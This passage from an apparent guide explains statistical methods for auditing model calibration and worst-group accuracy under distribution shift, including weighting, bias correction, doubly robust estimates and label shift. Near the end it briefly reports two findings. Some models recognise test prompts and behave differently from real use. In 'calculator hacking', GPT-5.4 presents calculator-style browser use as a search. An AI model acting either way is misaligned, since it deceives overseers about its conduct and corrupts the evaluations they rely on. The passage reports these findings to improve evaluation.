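A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues noticed part of the difficulty and asked what role y played in an expectation taken only over x. The published version states the covariate shift assumption that reviewers had asked for, but keeps the notation. Its claim that the estimate is unbiased when the weights are exact holds for each bin's signed total, but not after taking the absolute value. The paper's variance bound and control variates also assume a loss for each example, so a tester should apply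 them to the signed totals. The second control variate, correctness on the source, needs particular care because Wang and colleagues set its expected value to the model's confidence, which assumes the calibration that a test is supposed to check.

### Weighted squared error and log loss

Two slightly earlier papers avoid the difficulty by weighting losses that are defined for each example. The goal in all three papers was to adjust a model's confidence for a new domain, not to audit it.

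Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, used squared error, also known as the Brier score. If a(c) is the true accuracy of answers given with confidence c, then

average of (c − y)² = average of (c − a(c))² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c)).

The first term on the right is a squared calibration error. The second measures how mixed the right and wrong answers are at each confidence level. It cannot be negative, so the weighted Brier score is an upper bound on the squared calibration error in the target. Park and colleagues add a penalty for errors in the weights and choose the temperature that makes the bound small.

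Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, weighted the log loss instead, which is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one in the simple right-or-wrong case. For the assistant, the three measures are:

| Measure | Validation | Deployment, by weighting |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.75% | 8.25% |
| Brier score | 0.075 | 0.155 |
| Log loss | 0.27 | 0.51 |

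The Brier score doubles to 0.155, but only 0.007 of that comes from miscalibration. The rest reflects the lower accuracy and the mixture of right and wrong answers at each confidence level. As a bound on calibration error, the score is very loose, guaranteeing only that the error is below 40%. This is why Wang and colleagues preferred ECE. They also object that log loss can overemphasize extreme probabilities. A wrong answer adds 3.0 to the log loss at 95% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, before weighting, so with a weight of 6 a few such answers could dominate the total.

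On the other hand, a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence. Both of the other losses would penalize this, since on average they are lowest only when the model reports the true probability for each input. They also need no bins. Reporting a weighted Brier score next to the IW-ECE requires nothing extra and shows whether a fall in calibration error came with less informative confidence.

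Pampari and Ermon tested importance weighting with known true weights by changing the proportions of two classes of picture from 1:4 to 4:1. Calibration error on the target was 0.124 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.030 with the weighted version, close to the 0.027 from fitting on target labels. Results were mixed when a classifier estimated the weights. Weighting cut the error from 0.196 to 0.130 on digits from a new source, but raised it from 0.045 to 0.081 for product photographs and webcam pictures. In their simulations, either a small validation set or noisy weights could make weighting worse than no weighting.

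Wang and colleagues averaged results over nine shifts between picture styles. The calibration error was 26.8% without any adjustment, 16.8% with ordinary temperature scaling, 19.8% with Park and colleagues' method, 13.5% with Wang and colleagues' method and 6.2% with target labels. These are ordinary ECEs on labelled target pictures, so they measure the quality of the chosen temperature. An audit requires the error itself, and a weighted estimate can be several points away from the true error even if it ranks temperatures correctly.

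### Upward bias and the null check

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE on a finite test set. By chance, each bin has slightly too many or too few right answers, and because ECE uses absolute values, both add to the error.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because the absolute value folds the negative half of the estimates over onto the positive half. If a gap is estimated without bias, has a true value of e and a standard error of σ, and its error is roughly normal, the average absolute gap is

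σ √(2/π) × exp(−e² / 2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1].

When e is zero, this reduces to 0.8σ, a noise floor that better calibration cannot remove. The bias shrinks quickly as the true gap grows. In their illustration, a true gap of 1 point appears as 2.5 points on average, and elsewhere on the curve a true gap of 4.5 points appears as 4.7.

Adding up the floors of the bins gives the IW-ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated model:

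√(2/π) × Σ_m √( Σ w_i² c_i (1 − c_i) ) / Σ w_i.

For the assistant, this is about 1.0% without weights and 1.8% with them. Weighting makes the estimate noisier because a few answers carry much of the weight.

A simulation can replace the normal approximation. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes consistency sampling, which draws new labels from the model's predictions. To adapt it, we keep the questions, confidences, weights and bins, but replace every mark with a random one that is "right" with probability c. We then calculate the IW-ECE, and repeat the process a thousand times. The results show what a calibrated model would get on this test set. For the assistant, about 95% of the simulated values would lie below 3.7%.

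The ordinary ECE of 0.75% is below its floor of 1.0%, so there is no sign of overall miscalibration on the validation set. The IW-ECE of 8.25% is far above what chance variation in the marks would produce. But this check assumes the weights are correct, and bad weights can also produce a high IW-ECE.

Subtracting the whole floor would overcorrect, because the bias is largest for calibrated models and the assistant isn't calibrated. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that global inversion removed the most bias in their simulations, though it could slightly increase the average error when there was little bias to remove. This method shrinks all the observed gaps by the same factor, chosen so that the shrunken gaps, with noise added, would be expected to match the observed ones. It was designed for smooth calibration curves, but taking absolute values biases binned gaps in the same way. For the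 assistant, it would lower the IW-ECE only from 8.25% to about 8.1%, and would reduce the ordinary ECE to zero.

Folding also distorts comparisons between groups, as Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn, because smaller groups have higher floors. A perfectly calibrated assistant would show an average ECE of about 1.0% on the 800 routine questions and 5.2% on the 50 from second-language writers. This effect is much too small to explain the actual 25% for second-language writers, but if the two groups' ECEs were 2% and 6%, the difference would mean very little.

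### Choosing the bins

The noise floor rises roughly with the square root of the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues say the usual number is 15. With that many bins and the noise spread evenly among them, the assistant's weighted noise floor would be 5.1% instead of 1.8%. When Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with 200 test examples and 15 bins, the binned error was systematically large.

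Too few bins cause the opposite error, because positive and negative gaps cancel within a wide bin. With a single bin, the assistant's ordinary ECE falls from 0.75% to 0.25%. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) makes the related criticism that a single wildly wrong prediction may hardly change a bin's average. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive bounds on the bias and use them to find a number of bins that minimizes it. For a weighted test, the relevant sample size is the effective one, which needs checking in each bin. The 170 questions in the assistant's low bin have an effective sample size of only about 77.

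In tests by Roelofs and colleagues, bins with equal numbers of examples gave less biased estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width, some of which can be almost empty. With importance weights, the natural equivalent is to give each bin the same total weight. They also propose increasing the number of bins until accuracy stops rising steadily with confidence. This method is less suitable here because they justify it by assuming that a real calibration curve always rises and that shift is negligible, and under a real shift the most confident answers may be among the worst.

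The tester should fix the bins before calculating the error, then repeat the estimate and its noise floor with half as many bins and with twice as many. Published figures need the same caution. Zollo and colleagues used 12 bins, and with about 500 test questions, a perfectly calibrated signal as accurate as their 100-sample agreement could show an ECE of up to 0.035. The ECE they measured under language shift, 0.045, is close to that. The gap between 0.08 and 0.14 is harder to attribute to noise because they averaged over many models and language splits.

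### Bootstrap intervals that refit the weights

The null check tests whether the model could be calibrated. Estimating how badly calibrated it is requires an interval, and bootstrapping is the simplest way to get one. Each round resamples the validation set and the unlabelled deployment inputs with replacement, keeping each at its original size, and recalculates the IW-ECE. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a rough interval.

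The weights are also estimates, so each bootstrap round should refit them. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) recommends resampling the whole pipeline when every part of it is uncertain, and distinguishes this from an interval that treats the predictor as fixed. An audit of a finished model keeps the model fixed but refits the classifier behind the weights, and any rescaling of its probabilities, in each round. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* keeps its learned slices fixed while bootstrapping, so its intervals omit the uncertainty in finding those slices.

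Refitting the classifier on a bootstrap sample can make it overconfident, because copies of the same question may land in both its training folds and the held-out fold. All copies of a question should therefore go in the same fold. If one person wrote several of the questions, the tester should resample people instead of questions. Any correction for folding should also be applied in every bootstrap round, because resampling adds more noise, which is then folded too.

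For the assistant, the interval is roughly 4% to 13%. Re-estimating the three group shares from 500 deployment questions hardly changes it. If the weights came from a classifier on hundreds of features, refitting the classifier could make the interval much wider. Because IW-ECE cannot be negative, its bootstrap interval will almost never include zero, even for a calibrated model, which is one reason to report the null check beside it.

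### When covariate shift leaves calibration intact

A large shift need not harm calibration at all. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, proved exactly when it does not. Let r(x) be the probability that the model's answer to input x is right, which covariate shift leaves unchanged. Accuracy at each confidence level is the same in source and target if and only if

E_P[ r(x) | confidence = c ] = E_Q[ r(x) | confidence = c ], for every c.

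They call this the expectation consistency condition. The proof is short, because accuracy at a given confidence is the average of r(x) over the inputs that receive that confidence. The inputs that receive 95% confidence may change completely, as long as they are as hard on average as before.

Their example has one numerical input x and two classes. The source is a normal distribution centred on −0.5 and the target is its mirror image, centred on 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. For x between −2 and 2, the model gives the first class a probability of 1 − x²/4, while the true probability is 1 − |x|/2. The model gives 0.75 at both x = −1 and x = 1, where the true probability is 0.5. It is therefore overconfident by 25 percentage points at that level in both domains, even though the source has more inputs near −1 and the target has more near 1.

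A classifier trained to tell source data from target data would reach an AUC of 0.76 on this pair, compared with 0.715 for the invented assistant. Yet calibration error does not change in this example, while the assistant's rises by 7.5 points.

The condition holds accuracy constant at each confidence level, but not how often the model uses each level. In the mirror-image example those frequencies also stay the same, so ECE is unchanged. In general, a model that was perfectly calibrated on the source stays perfectly calibrated, but a miscalibrated model's ECE can rise if it more often uses the levels where its confidence and accuracy differ most.

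The assistant violates the condition. At 95% confidence its accuracy is 97% on group A, 86% on B and 67% on C, and group C's share of that bin rises from 4% to 25%. If all three accuracies had been equal, the tester would not have needed weights inside the bin and could have multiplied each bin's ordinary gap by its share of the deployment answers, the calculation that gave 1.0% above. This simpler estimate also has a lower noise floor, 1.2% instead of 1.8%. So it is worth comparing accuracy on heavily and lightly weighted questions within each confidence bin. If the accuracies agree closely, and there are enough heavily weighted questions to tell, the simpler estimate is better.

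Measuring confidence requires no labels, so the weights can also be checked against the deployment logs. The weights imply that 73% of deployment answers should have the higher confidence, compared with 83% in validation. If the logs show 60%, either the weights are wrong or the deployment inputs include a kind that validation lacked.

Dong and colleagues use their condition to argue against importance weighting. They say that matching the whole input distribution is more than calibration requires, and that weights become unstable when some inputs are far more common in the target than in the source. They instead train an extra output layer on the source labels to estimate the true class probabilities, then penalise the model during training if the average estimates differ between source and target at the same confidence.

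The objection to unstable weights is sound, and the assistant's group C is a small example of the problem. But the replacement relies on the extra layer being right about target inputs, and that layer learned only from source labels. Both methods lack evidence where the source has few similar examples. With a weighted estimate, you can see this from the huge weights and small effective sample size. The extra layer gives a probability even for inputs unlike its training data, and that probability may not indicate that the evidence is lacking.

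## When reweighted results mislead

A weighted estimate can be badly wrong even when the weights are moderate and the effective sample size is high. This happens when an assumption behind the weights is false, and inspecting the weights often doesn't reveal the problem.

### Inputs that the source lacks

Suppose the health service starts letting patients send photographs of medicine labels, and these make up 10% of deployment questions but none of the validation set. If the other groups keep their relative proportions, the normalised weights still give an accuracy of 80%, an IW-ECE of 8.25% and an effective sample size of 385. These figures would be the same even if photographs made up half of the questions. Only the average weight before normalising would reveal that the validation set is missing part of the deployment data.

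The logs contain the assistant's confidence on the new questions. If it is always 95%, the calibration error over the whole deployment is between 6.9% and 16.9%, depending on how many of those answers are right. Labeling some of these answers would narrow that range. With 50 labels, the photographs would add at most 0.7 points to the standard error of overall accuracy.

Landesberg and Narayan measured coverage separately from effective sample size when they reweighted a base system's answers to estimate the quality of other systems. For each system, they marked out a region containing 90% of its answers, using the average probability it assigned to each token, and measured the share of the base system's answers that fell inside. This share, the coverage, was 80% for a copy of the base system but only 19 to 49% for the three systems that differed from it, even though their effective sample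 sizes were high after smoothing. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logged answers when coverage is below 70%, a threshold they chose for detecting differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 prompts.

### Variables missing from the weights

Now suppose there are no photographs, but the service's records show only whether a question has several parts, not whether the writer is using a second language. Groups A and C then look the same. Together they make up 85% of validation and 70% of deployment, so each of their questions gets a weight of 0.82, while those in B still get 2. The estimate is

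0.70 × 92.9% + 0.30 × 80% = 89.1%.

The true figure is 80%. The effective sample size, meanwhile, has risen from 385 to 850, so the worse estimate has the better diagnostic.

This error, called omitted-variable bias, arises when a variable the team did not record affects accuracy and is still distributed differently in the source and target after weighting on the recorded variables. If the assistant were equally accurate for all writers, ignoring their language background would not bias the estimate.

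Evidence from social science suggests that such variables are common. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies in which 65 sites repeated the same experiments. They predicted each site's result from another's, adjusting for participants' recorded characteristics, such as age, gender, education and political views. The prediction intervals missed the actual results too often, even though the sites were trying to follow identical procedures.

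On a standardised scale, however, the unexplained shift was often smaller than the shift in the recorded characteristics. Intervals based on this pattern were reliable without being very wide. Jin and colleagues restrict the finding to cases where many small, accidental factors separate the sites. They give a change in recruitment strategy as a counterexample, and launching a product in a new country is probably closer to that.

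### Doubly robust estimation

A second model can protect an estimate against bad weights. A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model ĝ(x) that predicts the loss on each input:

estimate = average of ĝ(x) over the target + average of w(x) × [ℓ − ĝ(x)] over the source.

The first term is the predicted loss on the target, and the second uses the source labels to correct that prediction. Suppose ĝ predicts a 10% error rate for every question to the assistant. With the right weights of 0.5, 2 and 6, the correction is +10 points, which gives the true error rate of 20%. If the weights are all wrongly set to 1 but ĝ correctly predicts error rates of 5%, 20% and 40% for the three groups, the first term is 20% and the correction is zero, so the estimate is still 20%. If ĝ predicts 10% for every question and the weights are all set to 1, the estimate is 9%, the ordinary validation error.

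Guerdan and colleagues use this approach to estimate how people in a target population would rate a system's answers. They prompt a language model to rate each answer as a person with a given background would, and use those ratings as an input to ĝ. Raters may skip upsetting material, so the method also divides each weight by the probability that the rater finishes the task. In their simulations, its confidence intervals remained valid under stronger sampling bias than the intervals from earlier methods did.

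But the doubly robust estimator fails if ĝ and the weights both omit the same variable. When ĝ omits the writers' language background, it predicts an error rate of 7.1% for groups A and C together, and the doubly robust estimate is 10.9%, no better than weighting alone.

### A bound on the hidden error

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, derive a limit on this error. Let g and w be the loss prediction and the weight based on all relevant variables, and let g_h and w_h be the versions based only on the available representation of the text. Then

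true loss − estimated loss = E_P[ (g − g_h) × (w − w_h) ],

and the size of this error is at most ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν. For the assistant without language background, the five quantities are:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ² (fidelity) | average squared error of g_h in predicting the loss | 0.080 |
| ν² (overlap) | average squared weight | 1.18 |
| C_Y² | share of σ² that the missing variables would explain | 0.07 |
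| C_D² | proportional increase in ν² if the weights included them | 1.21 |
| ρ | correlation between g − g_h and w − w_h | 1 |

The paper defines ρ as the squared correlation, but the bound requires the correlation itself. The product is 9.1 points, which equals the difference between the estimated 89.1% and the true 80%.

A tester can estimate σ and ν from the data but has to assume values for the sensitivity parameters ρ, C_Y and C_D. One way to choose them is to hide a recorded variable and measure how strong it was. If the health service hides the number of parts, ρ × C_Y × C_D is 0.07, which gives a lower bound of 87% on accuracy. The true product for language background is 0.30, and the true accuracy is 7 points below that bound. This kind of benchmarking assumes that the missing variable is no stronger than the recorded ones.

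Plausible values of the product also vary widely between tasks. Lin and colleagues trained models to minimise the worst-case loss. In judging how positive a sentence is, where the hidden variable was the writer's intention, a value of about 0.8 gave the best results on the target. In detecting hate speech on a new website, the best value was 0.06. For the assistant, these values would allow errors of roughly 25 and 2 points.

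### GPT-4.1 on altered mathematics problems

Lin and colleagues tested their method on GPT-4.1 with MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, as the source. The targets came from MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of those problems. The simple versions change surface details such as the numbers, while the hard versions change the logic needed to solve the problem. They had the answers for both, so they could compare each estimate with GPT-4.1's actual performance.

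The weights and the loss predictions were fitted using six representations of the problems. Two used lists of word categories (LIWC and Empath), three used older language models (BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM), and one used GPT-4.1 itself. The doubly robust estimates were too optimistic for both targets, and more so for the hard problems.

The team then increased ρ × C_Y × C_D until the worst-case estimate matched the actual performance. The value required measures how much the representation leaves out. It was much larger for the hard problems than for the simple ones under every representation. On the hard problems, GPT-4.1's representation seemed to leave out the least.

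GPT-4.1 also found much less overlap between MATH and the hard problems than most of the other representations did. Their ν² was close to 1.2, equivalent to an effective sample size of 83%, which would normally be reassuring. But a hard problem can use nearly the same words as the original and still need a different solution. A representation that captures the words but not the reasoning makes the two sets look alike, so the weights are nearly equal and correct for almost nothing. A tester who chose the representation with the best overlap would have rejected GPT-4.1's in favour of a worse one. (Empath's estimate of ν² was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues take it as a possible sign of a severe lack of overlap.)

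A ν² near 1 can therefore mean either that little has changed or that the representation misses the change. To check, testers can read a sample of source and target inputs side by side and repeat the estimate with a stronger representation. If ν² then rises sharply, they should distrust the first estimate. The only variables worth adding to the representation are those likely to affect accuracy, because irrelevant ones can increase the error. In an example from *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), each irrelevant variable multiplies the main term of the error by 1 + τ²/3, where τ is the size of that variable's shift.

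Lin and colleagues also expected that GPT-4.1's training data included MATH but not MATH-Perturb. If memorised answers raised its source score, the bound would not strictly apply. The bound assumes that source and target overlap on hidden variables too, but they would not overlap on whether a problem was in the training data.

### When the same question has a different right answer

Suppose the health service expands into a region with different booking rules, so that the previously correct answers are now wrong for a tenth of routine questions. Accuracy on group A falls from 95% to 85.5%, and overall accuracy falls from 80% to 76.2%. Because the questions are the same, the weights don't change and the reweighted estimate stays at 80%.

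The team can fix this by re-marking the stored answers. Someone who knows the new region's rules writes a new answer key for the validation questions, and the same weights then give 76.2%. To save work, the team could first re-mark a sample of 100 questions drawn in proportion to their weights, which would contain about four affected questions. Checking only the questions with the largest weights would miss the change, because it affects routine questions, which have the smallest weights. If the correct answers change over time, the team will need to re-mark repeatedly.

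If the validation set already covers both regions, the team can instead add region to the variables used to compute the weights, which turns the problem back into covariate shift. Guerdan and colleagues similarly treat the rater's background as part of the input, since different groups may disagree about whether the same reply is toxic.

### Label shift mistaken for covariate shift

Input weights also fail under label shift, where only the class frequencies change. In the earlier flu example, 10% of source patients have flu. Of the patients with flu, 60% have both a cough and a fever, compared with 10% of those without it. A perfectly calibrated classifier gives a 40% probability of flu to patients with both symptoms and 4.7% to everyone else.

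During an outbreak, flu rises to 30% of patients, and the share with both symptoms rises from 15% to 25%. Input weights correct for the second change but assume that 40% of patients with both symptoms still have flu, so the weighted calibration error is zero. In fact 72% of them have it, as do 16% of the others. The true calibration error is

0.25 × |72 − 40| + 0.75 × |16 − 4.7| = 16.5 points.

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, developed an estimator for this case that weights the labels instead of the inputs. For the flu classifier, it works like this:

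1. Estimate flu's share of the target, π, from the unlabelled patients. The 25% with both symptoms must equal 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π), so π is 30%.
2. Divide the target share of each class by its source share. The weight is 3 for flu and 0.78 for no flu.
3. In each confidence bin, divide the weighted source cases of flu by the target patients. For every 1,000 patients, the source has 60 flu cases with both symptoms, and the target has 250 patients with both symptoms. The estimated frequency of flu is 60 × 3 / 250 = 72%. In the other bin it is 40 × 3 / 750 = 16%.
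4. Average the gaps between these frequencies and the classifier's probabilities over the target patients, which gives 16.5 points.

With more classes, the first step can use a table of how often the classifier confuses each class with the others. Popordanoska and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the weights on an image dataset with 100 classes. The most accurate was RLLS, which uses such a table and limits how far noise can distort the weights. Knowing the true label weights improved the estimates further. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the weights can also update the classifier's probabilities for the target, which can help correct the classifier. In this example, the update would raise a probability of 40% to 72%.

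The unlabelled data cannot show which kind of shift has occurred. If 25% of patients have both symptoms, then 30% have flu and the calibration error is 16.5 points under label shift, whereas 13.5% have flu and the error is zero under covariate shift. Knowing what causes what can help. Flu causes the symptoms, so an outbreak should change the number of cases but not the symptoms of each case, which suggests label shift. For the health assistant, the content of a question determines its right answer, so covariate shift is the more natural assumption. Testing 100 random patients for flu would probably identify the shift, because the standard error would be under 5 points.

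The estimator requires a fixed list of classes, and every class in the target must also occur in the source. Labelling standards can also cause errors. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a case where the target's annotation standard could not represent one of the classes. The procedures the paper tested for estimating class shares and detecting the problem did not reveal this, so a tester would have to learn it from the target data's documentation.

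### Test prompts that models recognise

Some models can tell a test prompt from real use. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, but almost 100% of the prompts in traditional test sets. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models had lower success rates in agent safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate in opposite directions. Weighting cannot correct for this if every source prompt looks like a test, because it only changes how much each prompt counts. OpenAI avoids the problem by replaying real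 conversations and having the new model write a final answer to replace the old one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these as evaluations.

### The transport audit

A small labelled sample from the target can expose any of these failures. Landesberg and Narayan call this check a transport audit because it tests whether a relationship learned in one setting holds in another. They fitted a formula on their base system's answers to predict an expensive judge's score from a cheap judge's score. For each new system, they checked whether the average residual, the expensive judge's score minus the predicted one, was zero. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per system.

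The copy of the base system, the version with another prompt and the larger model all passed. The deliberately unhelpful system had an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the formula overrated its answers. Every system received the same prompts, so comparing prompts could not have revealed the problem. Landesberg and Narayan did not report an absolute score for this system, though they could still safely rank it last. Subtracting 0.31 would correct the average but not the errors on particular kinds of answers, so they recommend either refitting the formula with labels from the new system or withholding the estimate.

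To audit a weighted accuracy, the tester compares it with the accuracy on freshly labelled deployment answers. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the misleading estimate of 89.1%, whose own standard error is only 1.2 points, the audit would perform as follows:

| Labels from deployment | Smallest significant difference | Chance of detecting the 9-point error |
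|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.3 points | 35% |
| 100 | 8.2 points | 59% |
| 200 | 6.0 points | 84% |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 98% |

With 50 labels, the bad weighted estimate would pass about two times in three. It is therefore safer to set a margin in advance and accept the weighted estimate only if the whole confidence interval for its difference from the direct estimate lies within that margin. Otherwise, the tester should report the direct estimate, even if its confidence interval is wide.

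Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking residuals within ten bands of predicted score. For calibration, the tester can compare the average of y − c in each confidence bin with the weighted estimate of that average from the source data.

The audit should use answers the model gave in real use, since a test set-up can introduce its own errors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's replays, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. One misbehaviour was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2.

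To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own production conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and prompts were the same as in real use, any systematic difference had to come from the replay environment, such as tools that responded differently. These environment differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A team whose audit fails should run the same comparison before changing its weights.

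## Measuring worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group in a list. It needs no weights, so it avoids the errors that reweighting produces when a tester misjudges how the inputs have changed.

### A lower bound for any mix

Let β_g be group g's share of the deployment inputs, whatever it turns out to be. If accuracy within each group stays the same, then

acc(Q) = Σ β_g × acc_g

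≥ (Σ β_g) × min acc_g = min acc_g.

The second line replaces every group's accuracy with the lowest one, and the shares add up to 1. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used the same idea for training. Yang and colleagues explain that minimising the highest average loss over all possible mixes of groups is equivalent to minimising the loss on the worst group.

For the invented assistant, the bound is 60%, its accuracy on questions from second-language writers (group C). A team that can rule out extreme mixes gets a higher bound. If the health service is sure that group C will never send more than half the questions, the worst possible mix is half C and half B, which raises the bound to 70%.

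If accuracy within any group could drop by up to 5 points, the bound drops by 5 points too. The drop can be much larger when a group contains several kinds of input in proportions that can shift. *Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CT scans of accident patients, where models had to detect bowel injuries. Among patients without a bowel injury, MedCLIP, a medical image-text model with no training on the task, correctly found no bowel injury in 84% of the 50 with nothing wrong in the abdomen but only 33% of the 58 with an injured liver, spleen or kidney. If all these patients were put in one group, which would be a natural choice, the model's accuracy on that group could be anywhere from 33% to 84%, depending on the proportion with other injuries.

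The samples are small, but the 95% intervals are far apart (71 to 92% and 22 to 46%). The 50 patients came from the training data, which could have inflated the results for models trained on it, but not for MedCLIP.

### Choosing the groups

The tester can start by defining groups based on known risks, such as language background, age, region or type of camera. If the model might be using a shortcut, the tester should also make a group for each combination of the attribute behind the shortcut and the right answer.

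The hypothetical skin-cancer classifier that relies only on ink shows why. Half its photographs show cancer, and there is ink on 90% of the cancers and 5% of the harmless lesions. The lowest accuracy depends on the grouping:

| Grouping | Accuracy in each group | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| By diagnosis | cancer 90%, harmless 95% | 90% |
| By ink | marked 95%, unmarked 90% | 90% |
| By both | marked cancer 100%, unmarked cancer 0%, marked harmless 0%, unmarked harmless 100% | 0% |

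The first two groupings seem to guarantee at least 90% accuracy, but the classifier gets only 50% in the clinic without ink marks. This is because the mix within the "unmarked" group changes: cancers make up about 10% of the unmarked photographs in the source and half of them in the new clinic. Grouping the photographs by both attributes at once reveals the problem.

Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for shortcut learning, has a group for each combination of bird type (water or land) and background. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 are in the largest group and 56 in the smallest. A free-text assistant has no fixed list of labels, but testers can group its test cases by each combination of an attribute and the kind of answer that is correct, such as "see a doctor today" or "treat this at home".

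A model can also do badly on a combination of attributes while doing reasonably well on each. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) cite a study by Buolamwini and Gebru in which commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups. But groups shrink quickly as attributes are combined. In a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients, Herlihy and colleagues counted 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

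Combining n yes-or-no attributes gives 2ⁿ groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that a European audit covering six attributes, including ethnicity and nationality, could involve 2,592 groups. Auditors often drop the smallest groups or merge them into "other", which can hide the people the model serves worst. The medical imaging toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) lets the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. A tester who uses such limits should list the excluded groups, because the reported worst-group accuracy doesn't cover them.

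### Groups that nobody recorded

If a dataset doesn't record the attribute that defines the groups, a foundation model may be able to label it, provided the tester can describe it. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested this on two image and two text benchmarks with known shortcuts. The models' worst-group accuracy was 87 to 95% at identifying the shortcut attribute, such as the background behind a bird, but only 59 to 78% on the actual task.

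The team then used GPT-4V to label chest drains in 2,400 X-rays. Doctors use drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. The public labels didn't include drains, but with GPT-4V's labels the team found a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

Labelling errors distort measured accuracy most in rare groups. Suppose a language model is used to label which of an assistant's 1,000 questions come from second-language writers. It correctly labels 45 of the 50 that do, but also wrongly includes 5% of the other 950, or about 48. If these mistakes are unrelated to whether the assistant was right, measured accuracy for the group will be about 77% instead of 60%. The tester should check a sample of the labels by hand before relying on them.

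When nobody can name the attribute that defines the groups, accuracy on the worst class is a partial substitute. Yang and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training on six datasets. Stopping when worst-class accuracy peaked gave a worst-group accuracy that averaged 1.8 points below the best achievable. Stopping when overall accuracy peaked gave one that averaged 15 points below the best, and 31 points below on one set of chest X-rays. Worst-class accuracy can help a team choose a model, but it can't replace a test on groups, since the ink classifier has a worst-class accuracy of 90% and an accuracy of zero on unmarked cancers.

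The remaining option is to search the data for subsets where the model does badly, as OODSelect searches for subsets where the ranking of models reverses. Any such search will find subsets that fit, even if only by chance.

### How many examples a group needs

The assistant answered 30 of the 50 questions in group C correctly. For an observed accuracy p̂ on n examples, the Wilson interval is

The 95% Wilson score interval for a group's accuracy is [ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), where p̂ is the group's observed accuracy, n is the number of test examples in the group, and z = 1.96.

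The Wilson interval for group C is 46 to 72%. The simpler interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is similar here but is unreliable for small groups with very high or low accuracy. If the model gets 10 out of 10 right, the simpler interval is 100% with no uncertainty, while Wilson's is 72 to 100%.

Narrowing group C's interval to about 5 points either way would take 369 questions. Because group C makes up only 5% of the validation mix, a random sample would need about 7,400 questions to include that many, so testers usually set a quota for each group.

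Both formulas assume that examples are independent. Herlihy and colleagues also used a speech dataset with 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. A model's results on clips from the same speaker tend to be correlated, so an interval that treats the clips as independent would be too narrow.

With small samples, the result can also depend on where the burden of proof lies. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two tests for a required accuracy c. The "optimist" assumes that every group meets the requirement until the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist" assumes that some group falls short until the data show that all of them pass. Suppose the health service requires 70%. By their one-sided limits, the accuracy on group C could plausibly be as high as 71% or as low as 49%, so the assistant passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's.

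The optimist's test is also easier to pass with less data. If the assistant had answered only five questions from group C and got three right, the upper limit would be 96%. The pessimist's test makes more sense for a safety requirement because a developer has to collect enough evidence to pass it.

### Testing many groups at once

With many groups, some will look bad by chance. If 100 groups all have exactly the required accuracy, about five will test significantly below it at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of groups. For the assistant's three groups, z rises from 1.96 to 2.39, and the intervals become 93 to 97% for A, 71 to 87% for B and 43 to 75% for C. With at least 95% confidence, each interval contains its group's true accuracy, so the true worst-group accuracy is between 43% and 75%.

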